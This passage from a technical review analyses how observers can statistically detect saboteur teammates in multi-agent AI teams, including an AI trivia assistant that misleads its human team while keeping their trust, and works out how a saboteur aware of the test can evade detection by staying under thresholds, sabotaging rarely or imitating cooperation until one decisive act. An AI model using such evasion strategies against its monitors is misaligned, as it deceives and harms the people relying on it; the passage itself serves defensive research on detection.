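A second sum tracks scores that are too high, which come from actions unusually close to the prediction. The detector therefore also flags a teammate for being too predictable. If a robot with four action dimensions always did exactly what the network predicted, this sum would rise by 0.91 per step when w is 0.5. Such a robot would be abnormal, but it might be doing its job perfectly.

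The researchers tested the new detector in four tasks, with 500 episodes per attack. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three predators chase one prey, and in World Comm, four agents with a leader hunt another agent. In Pistonball, ten pistons push a ball across the screen. The attacks were the most harmful actions an adversary could learn, purely random actions, and small changes to the victim's normal actions in a harmful direction. The table shows the new detector's AUC, with the 2023 detector's in brackets. To use the older detector here, the researchers divided each action dimension into a few intervals.

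| Task | Most harmful actions | Random actions | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 (0.972) | 0.995 (0.855) | 0.674 (0.566) |
| Tag | 0.993 (0.948) | 0.843 (0.893) | 0.653 (0.858) |
| World Comm | 0.995 (0.821) | 0.677 (0.713) | 0.884 (0.913) |
| Pistonball | 0.999 (0.758) | 0.997 (0.970) | 0.581 (0.554) |

The new detector was nearly perfect against the most harmful attack in every environment, but the older one did better in four of the other eight comparisons. The researchers suggest that a small change may push an action into a different interval, which the older detector treats as a completely different action. They also say the attacks that escaped detection did little damage, but this isn't quite true of random actions in World Comm, which reduced the team's reward by about two-thirds as much as the worst attack did.

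The covariances were essential for detecting random actions. When the network assumed that the parts of an action varied independently, the AUC against random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, little better than guessing. The parts of a normal action are correlated, like the movements of a person's legs when walking, and a model that ignores this treats a much wider range of movements as normal.

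The Gaussian model seems to fit well on average. In Multiwalker, normal play had an average score of −2.010, close to the predicted −2, and the other tasks were similarly close. But extreme scores cause the false accusations, and they could be more common than the model predicts even when the average is correct. The researchers also set w separately for each task, using 0.05 in Pistonball, 0.75 in Tag and 0.5 in the other two. These values were usually at or near the best of three they tried, so the published AUCs may be slightly optimistic if they chose w using the same attacks.

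Tracking the teammate's actions worked much better than looking for anomalies in the observer's own observations. A detector that used only those observations had an AUC of 0.61 against the worst attack in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag, and it couldn't have identified which agent was responsible.

### How long detection took

In the ten-agent StarCraft battle, where an episode can last 150 steps, the 2023 detector found both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false accusation rate near zero. The attacks must be blatant to be detected that quickly, because any test with error rates of 1% and 5% needs at least 0.42 nats of evidence per step to finish in an average of 10 steps. That is about half of what the outright saboteur reveals at the junction.

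Detection took a larger share of the episode in the predator–prey chase, which lasts only 25 steps. The predators have five actions and choose almost evenly among them at first, so their early actions provide little evidence of their objective. In StarCraft, each unit has more than ten actions, and the network assigns some of them extremely low probabilities, so an attacker that picks one is easy to detect.

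Such unlikely actions are particularly important because the detector averages scores. In the factory, a harmful action scores −1.386 and a helpful one scores 0, so a robot whose first action is harmful immediately has the lowest average possible. With any threshold that could ever lead to an accusation, the detector would accuse the 20% of cooperative robots whose first action is harmful, unless the observer waited for a minimum number of actions. The SPRT avoids this problem because it adds up evidence, and one harmful action isn't enough to reach its threshold. In StarCraft, an attacker's score can drop far below anything a normal teammate produces, so a useful threshold is possible.

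When attacks began at a random point in the first half of a StarCraft episode, average detection times rose to as much as about 20 steps. The detector averaged over the whole episode, so the honest actions before the attack diluted the harmful ones. Averaging over only the last few actions didn't solve this. Short averages fluctuate more, so the researchers had to lower the threshold to keep false accusations at 1%, which slowed detection.

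The 2025 detector found the most harmful attacks in fewer than five steps on average in all four tasks, at a very low false accusation rate. In Multiwalker, it found them almost immediately. But these delays aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the 2025 average includes only attacks that the detector caught, while the 2023 average counts the delay for a missed attack as lasting until the end of the episode. If a detector catches 90% of attacks after four steps and misses the rest in 25-step episodes, its average delay is 4 steps by the 2025 definition and 6.1 by the 2023 one.

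### What more actions add

Studies that classify the same agents from shorter and longer recordings show more directly how much the extra evidence helps. *Know Your Enemy*, a student abstract by Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion for the 2023 AAAI conference, does this with opponents instead of teammates. In its simulated football game, a kicker faces a goalkeeper that either plays normally or has learned to confuse the kicker by contorting on the ground.

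The best classifier of single time steps was right about 71% of the time, and a recurrent network that saw whole episodes was right about 98% of the time. Unlike the anomaly detectors, both classifiers learned from labelled examples of normal and adversarial play, so they are closer to a test of two hypotheses. If a classifier trains on equal numbers of each and its probabilities are accurate, the log of its odds equals the summed log-likelihood ratio. A designer can therefore approximate the SPRT's sum without writing down either policy.

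For live use, the researchers averaged the network's last 35 outputs and set two thresholds, with an "unsure" region between them. This resembles an SPRT, except that they chose the thresholds by experiment instead of deriving them from target error rates. A longer workshop paper, *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours* (2023), shows that raising the threshold for calling a goalkeeper normal reduces errors but delays judgements. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier had judged 163 of 250 episodes correctly and 6 wrongly by 40% of the way through. Raising it to 0.8 cut the correct judgements at that point to 109 and the wrong ones to zero.

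Correct verdicts on adversarial goalkeepers took 36% of the episode on average, or roughly 100 steps. If each step independently gave a 71% chance of a right answer, a test would need at least about 11 steps to reach error rates of 1% and 5%. The 35-step averaging explains some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the goalkeeper's body barely moves between steps, so successive steps repeat much of the same evidence. An observer that treated the steps as independent would quickly become overconfident.

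The workshop paper also tested whether the classifiers could tell hostility from incompetence. Given labelled examples of random play, they still separated normal goalkeepers from abnormal ones accurately, but they had trouble telling random goalkeepers from adversarial ones. The version that used the kicker's own neural activity was right only 68% of the time on those two groups. Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much, because their kicker responds to an adversarial goalkeeper by ignoring its movements, and ignoring a random goalkeeper is harmless. This response raised the kicker's average win rate against adversarial goalkeepers from 55% to 72%. But mistaking a clumsy teammate for a hostile one matters a great deal when a team is deciding whether to exclude a member. The experiments also used the same three adversarial goalkeepers for training and testing, so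 they don't show whether the classifier would recognise a new one.

*Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested whether a language model, as an outside observer, could detect an AI assistant working against its human teammates. Each of 25 teams had three people and an AI assistant that suggested answers in a 25-round trivia game. The assistant was helpful for 10 rounds and then tried to make the team fail for 15, sometimes giving good answers to keep the players' trust. The observer read the players' chat, everyone's answers and how much each player trusted the others, but not the questions. The researchers write that it didn't see the correct answers either, but the prompt they print includes them, so the model could probably just count bad suggestions.

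With ten rounds, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 classified the assistant correctly 81% and 82% of the time, while GPT-4o did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. With five rounds, GPT-4.1 and o3 scored 79% and 82%, so doubling the number of rounds made almost no difference. A likelihood-ratio test would normally improve a lot with twice as many rounds. The models may have processed the longer records poorly, or the adversaries they missed may have behaved much like helpful assistants throughout. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might do better.

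With only one round, every model without extra training called the assistant helpful every time. Musaffar and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards trusting other machines. The answer could also be reasonable, because one suspicious round shouldn't convince a model that assumes sabotage is rare. But a yes-or-no answer then hides whatever evidence the round contained, so the observer needs a probability or a ratio to combine with the next round's.

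After training on 50 labelled rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every adversarial round but also flagged 17.8% of normal ones. The researchers accused the assistant once the number of flagged rounds reached a threshold, and accuracy peaked at about 78% with a threshold of three. The count can only rise, so a helpful assistant would reach three false flags after about 17 rounds on average.

The SPRT would use the same flags differently. The adversarial assistant attacked in 260 of its 375 rounds. If the model flags this assistant's honest rounds as often as it flags a helpful assistant's rounds, it will flag about 75% of the adversarial assistant's rounds. Each flag then adds 1.44 nats, and each unflagged round subtracts 1.18. Against an adversarial assistant, the sum grows by an average of 0.78 nats per round, so error rates of 1% and 5% would require at least 5.4 rounds on average. This calculation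 assumes that the rounds are independent, which is doubtful because the same people play in all of them. If something about one team's chat causes an error in the first round, it will probably cause another in the next.

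## What can be guaranteed if the teammate knows it is being tested?

A miss rate applies only to a saboteur with the action probabilities the observer specified as H1. The factory test accuses at four net harmful actions and clears at three net helpful ones, and an outright saboteur escapes it 1.6% of the time. A saboteur that knows the thresholds can escape every time by helping three times, getting cleared and then doing harm. Removing the lower threshold doesn't fix this, because the saboteur can keep the same count as the observer and help whenever one more harmful action would lead to an accusation.

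The limit on false accusations still holds, because it depends only on how cooperative teammates behave. But the limit on misses no longer does, because the teammate can now choose the probabilities under H1, perhaps changing them before every action. The observer needs a limit that holds for every choice the teammate could make.

### Two games between a tester and an adversary

One way to get such a limit is to treat the test as a game. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (Pan, Li and Tan, 2022) models an adversary that knows which hypothesis is true and wants to delay the verdict. The adversary randomly alters each observation before the tester sees it, but the altered distribution must stay within a fixed distance of the original. The tester knows this distance and commits to a test whose error rates stay below α under every permitted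 alteration. The tester's payoff is a weighted sum, over the hypotheses, of ln(1/α) divided by the average length of the test.

As α shrinks towards zero, the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The adversary alters the observations so that the distributions under the different hypotheses are as close as possible in KL divergence. The tester stops when the observed frequencies are far enough from every distribution the rival hypotheses allow.

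In the paper's simplest example, there are two outcomes. One has probability 0.38 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second, and the adversary can move each probability by up to 0.025. The adversary moves them to 0.405 and 0.475, which cuts the evidence per observation from about 0.030 nats to 0.010. (The paper prints a value nearer 0.011, but its formula gives 0.010.) This small distortion therefore makes the test about three times as long.

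Pan and colleagues also consider an adversary that doesn't know which hypothesis is true and has to use the same alteration under both. The tester does at least as well against this adversary as against one that knows, though Pan and colleagues couldn't find an equilibrium for this case. The model might fit someone tampering with the observer's camera, but a saboteur presumably knows that it is a saboteur.

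The adversary in that game picks one alteration and sticks to it. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary adapt. Each hypothesis has a set of distributions, and before every observation the adversary looks at everything that has happened so far and picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set. The tester commits to a stopping rule and a decision rule, and the test's error rates are calculated against the worst adversary for that test.

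In the long run, an adversary gains nothing by reacting to the test's history. If the tester caps both error rates at the same small β, the average length of the best test approaches ln(1/β) divided by the smallest KL divergence between the two sets. An adversary can force this length by using the closest distribution every time, regardless of the history. Brandão, Harrow and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for fixed-length tests in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (2013).

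The 2025 paper also describes how the two errors trade off. An *error exponent* is the log of one over an error rate, divided by the average number of observations. The average is over cooperative teammates for false accusations and over adversarial ones for misses. The product of the two exponents can't exceed the product of the two smallest KL divergences, one in each direction. The tester can reach any point on that limit by adjusting its thresholds.

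### The worst-case pair in the factory

Suppose a cooperative robot does harm with a probability of at most 0.2 at each choice and a saboteur with a probability of at least 0.6. Either can vary its behaviour freely within those limits. The closest pair is a cooperative robot at exactly 0.2 and a saboteur at exactly 0.6, the partial saboteur from the running example. The observer runs the ordinary test for that pair, so a harmful action multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and a helpful one halves it.

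If a cooperative robot's current probability of harm is p, the expected factor is

3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 2.5p

This is at most 1 whenever p is at most 0.2. The ratio therefore has no tendency to grow, however the robot's behaviour depends on the past. For a saboteur with probability of harm q, the expected factor for the inverse ratio is

q/3 + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 5q/3

This is at most 1 whenever q is at least 0.6. An observer can accuse the teammate when the ratio reaches 100 and clear it when the ratio falls to 1/20. By the argument behind Ville's inequality, false accusations then stay below 1% and misses below 5%, even if a saboteur knows the thresholds and watches the ratio.

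There is also a limit to how long a saboteur can delay the verdict. Its sum rises by at least 0.382 nats per action on average and can overshoot the upper threshold by at most 1.099, so the test lasts at most (4.605 + 1.099)/0.382 = 14.9 actions on average. No test with these error rates can guarantee an average below 10.9. The saboteur does at most about 12 units of damage on average before the verdict. If it does harm more than 60% of the time, it does more damage per action, but the evidence against it grows by a larger proportion, so this limit still holds.

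With only two actions, the same pair is closest in both directions. With three or more, the pair that makes cooperative robots hardest to identify may differ from the pair that makes saboteurs hardest to identify. Modak and colleagues therefore keep two likelihood ratios, one for each pair, and stop the test when either ratio reaches its threshold.

### When no test can separate the hypotheses

All of this requires a gap between the two sets. Brandão and colleagues use coins to show how a gap can disappear. Telling a coin whose chance of heads is at most 1/3 from one whose chance is at least 2/3 is no harder than telling a 1/3 coin from a 2/3 coin. But nobody can tell a fair coin from an adversary that holds both a 1/3 coin and a 2/3 coin, because the adversary can pick one at random before every toss, which makes the chance of heads exactly 1/2 each time.

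The same thing can happen in the factory. Suppose H0 is the robot with the worn gripper, which does harm 40% of the time. A saboteur that behaves like an outright saboteur in a random third of its choices and like a normal cooperative robot in the rest also does harm 40% of the time. The observer has to compare all the mixtures each side can produce, and no test works if both sides can produce the same one.

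An observer who chooses the suspect's jobs may be able to expose a saboteur that knows it is being tested. *Hypothesis Testing for Adversarial Channels* (Modak, Sangwan and colleagues, 2023) studies a tester that chooses inputs while an adversary chooses how the outputs depend on them. If the adversary can predict the input, the tester needs at least one input for which the mixtures of outputs possible under the two hypotheses don't overlap. Unpredictable inputs can help when the adversary must settle on its response before it learns the input, because a single mixture must then match cooperative behaviour on every input. If such a mixture exists, no choice of inputs helps, even if the tester adapts them to what it has seen. A robot usually sees its job before it acts, so the observer needs a job on which the saboteur can't look cooperative without giving up its sabotage.

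### Harm below the limit

A real saboteur can choose to do harm less than 60% of the time. Suppose the observer accuses when the ratio reaches 100 and never clears anyone, and the saboteur does harm whenever one more harmful action would keep the ratio below 100. The table shows how much harm this saboteur can do in 1,000 choices at the junction, where a cooperative robot averages 200 harmful actions. The second column gives the delay for an outright saboteur that doesn't adjust to the test.

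| Probability of harm under H1 | Average actions to accuse an unadjusted outright saboteur | Harmful actions possible without an accusation | Extra damage in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.7 | 501 | 602 |
| 0.6 | 7.0 | 389 | 378 |
| 0.3 | 16.3 | 256 | 112 |
| Learned by the plug-in method | 7.2 | 252 | 104 |

Testing for a milder saboteur leaves less room for undetected harm but eventually slows the test. The plug-in method, which predicts the next action from the teammate's record so far, does well on both harm and speed. It has no fixed H1 for the saboteur to stay below, so to avoid detection the saboteur must lower its rate of harm as the record grows. In 10,000 choices, the saboteur can do harm 2,173 times, 1.7 percentage points more often than a cooperative robot. In 1,000 choices, the difference is 5.2 points. The total extra harm still grows, but more slowly than the number of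 choices.

### What changes when actions have consequences

The games assume that the sets of distributions are the same at every step. But a teammate's options depend on where it is, and a saboteur partly controls where it goes. While fetching a part or driving through the aisle, a saboteur can behave exactly as a cooperative robot would and lose almost nothing by doing so.

The error limits still hold if the teammate knows it is being tested, because the observer can use the closest pair of distributions in each state and the expected factor is still at most 1. The limit on delay no longer holds, because the smallest KL divergence is zero in some states and the saboteur can stay in them.

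The games also give the adversary no task beyond confusing or delaying the tester, so its payoff doesn't include the harm it does along the way. A real saboteur wants to cause damage and might care only about the total over an episode. It can then behave cooperatively at almost every step. Assuming a minimum level of harm per step rules out this behavior.

Another assumption is that any outcome possible under one hypothesis is possible under the other. It fails if, for example, only a robot working against its team would ever throw a part down the stairwell. This helps the observer, because one such throw would identify the robot as an adversary, provided the model of cooperation is right.

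*Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) adds a task by placing a sequential test inside a leader–follower game of deception and counter-deception.

### Harm against detectability in trained teams

Experiments can partly answer how much damage a trained adversary can do while avoiding detection. Kazari and colleagues tested their 2023 detector, which scores how normal a teammate's actions look, against adversaries that had access to its predictions and thresholds. The adversaries differed in how much weight they gave to looking normal.

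For each adversary, the researchers measured the share of attacks detected at a fixed false accusation rate. They also measured the team's remaining performance, on a scale from 0 (performance under an adversary that did not try to hide) to 1 (performance with no attack). In the two StarCraft battles and the predator–prey chase, adversaries that were harder to detect generally did less damage, because looking normal required them to act more like the agent they had replaced, which helped the team. In the ten-agent battle, the detector still caught a mildly cautious adversary in fewer than ten steps on average.

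The exception was foraging, where an adversary did as much damage as the undisguised attack while the detector caught it only about 20% of the time.

Kazari and colleagues offer two possible explanations, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict what another should be doing. Or the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's policy causes a large loss. Better sensors or shared observations would help with the first problem, but the second would limit any test, because the harmful policy would be close to the cooperative one.

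A detection rate of 20% per episode is not as bad if the adversary has to keep attacking. If detections were independent, the adversary would go unnoticed for ten episodes about 11% of the time. But it would do full damage in several episodes before being caught, and the team would have ten chances to make a false accusation.

The paper also proves a limited guarantee about attacks it calls "expectedly undetectable", whose average normality score never falls below the threshold. No such attack can do more damage than the best solution to an easier problem, which constrains only a discounted average of the scores. But these attacks may still trigger alarms in particular episodes. The bound is also valid only if it uses the best solution to the easier problem, and a search that misses that solution will make the detector look safer than it is.

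### Is a perfect imitator harmless?

The trade-off suggests that the observer need not worry about an adversary that imitates a cooperative teammate perfectly. If an adversary can avoid detection only by acting cooperatively, then a perfect imitator is undetectable but also harmless.

The argument holds as long as the imitation is complete. If a hostile teammate's action probabilities match a cooperative agent's in every situation, every history is as likely as it would be with a cooperative agent, so the team's expected reward is the same.

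"Every situation" has to include those that haven't come up yet. Suppose a robot delivers 99 parts as a cooperative robot would, then pushes the hundredth, a machine worth 500 units, down the stairwell. Under the hypothesis that it is waiting to do this, its first 99 deliveries are exactly as probable as under H0. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1 during those deliveries, and the observer can neither accuse the robot nor clear it. An observer testing for a saboteur that does harm all the time would almost certainly have cleared the robot long before the hundredth delivery, but only of being that kind of saboteur.

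The push reveals that the robot is working against its team, but only after the machine is lost. If the decisive action is one that honest robots sometimes take by mistake, such as picking the wrong truck, it may be only weak evidence even then.

A saboteur can also make itself hard to catch by sabotaging rarely. Suppose it pushes the machine in only one episode in a hundred and otherwise imitates a cooperative robot perfectly. Its history then differs from a cooperative robot's in at most 1% of episodes, so a test that accuses cooperative robots at most 1% of the time can accuse this one at most 2% of the time. The loss averages only 5 units per episode, but all of it falls in the few episodes where the saboteur pushes the machine.

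How bad this is depends on how much a single action can destroy. If each of the 99 deliveries is worth 1 unit, a robot that then destroys 500 units leaves the team 401 units worse off than it would be without the robot. If the robot could destroy at most 50 units, the team would still be 49 units ahead. A second robot that has to approve any move near the stairwell would lower the possible loss without needing to know whether the first is working for the team.
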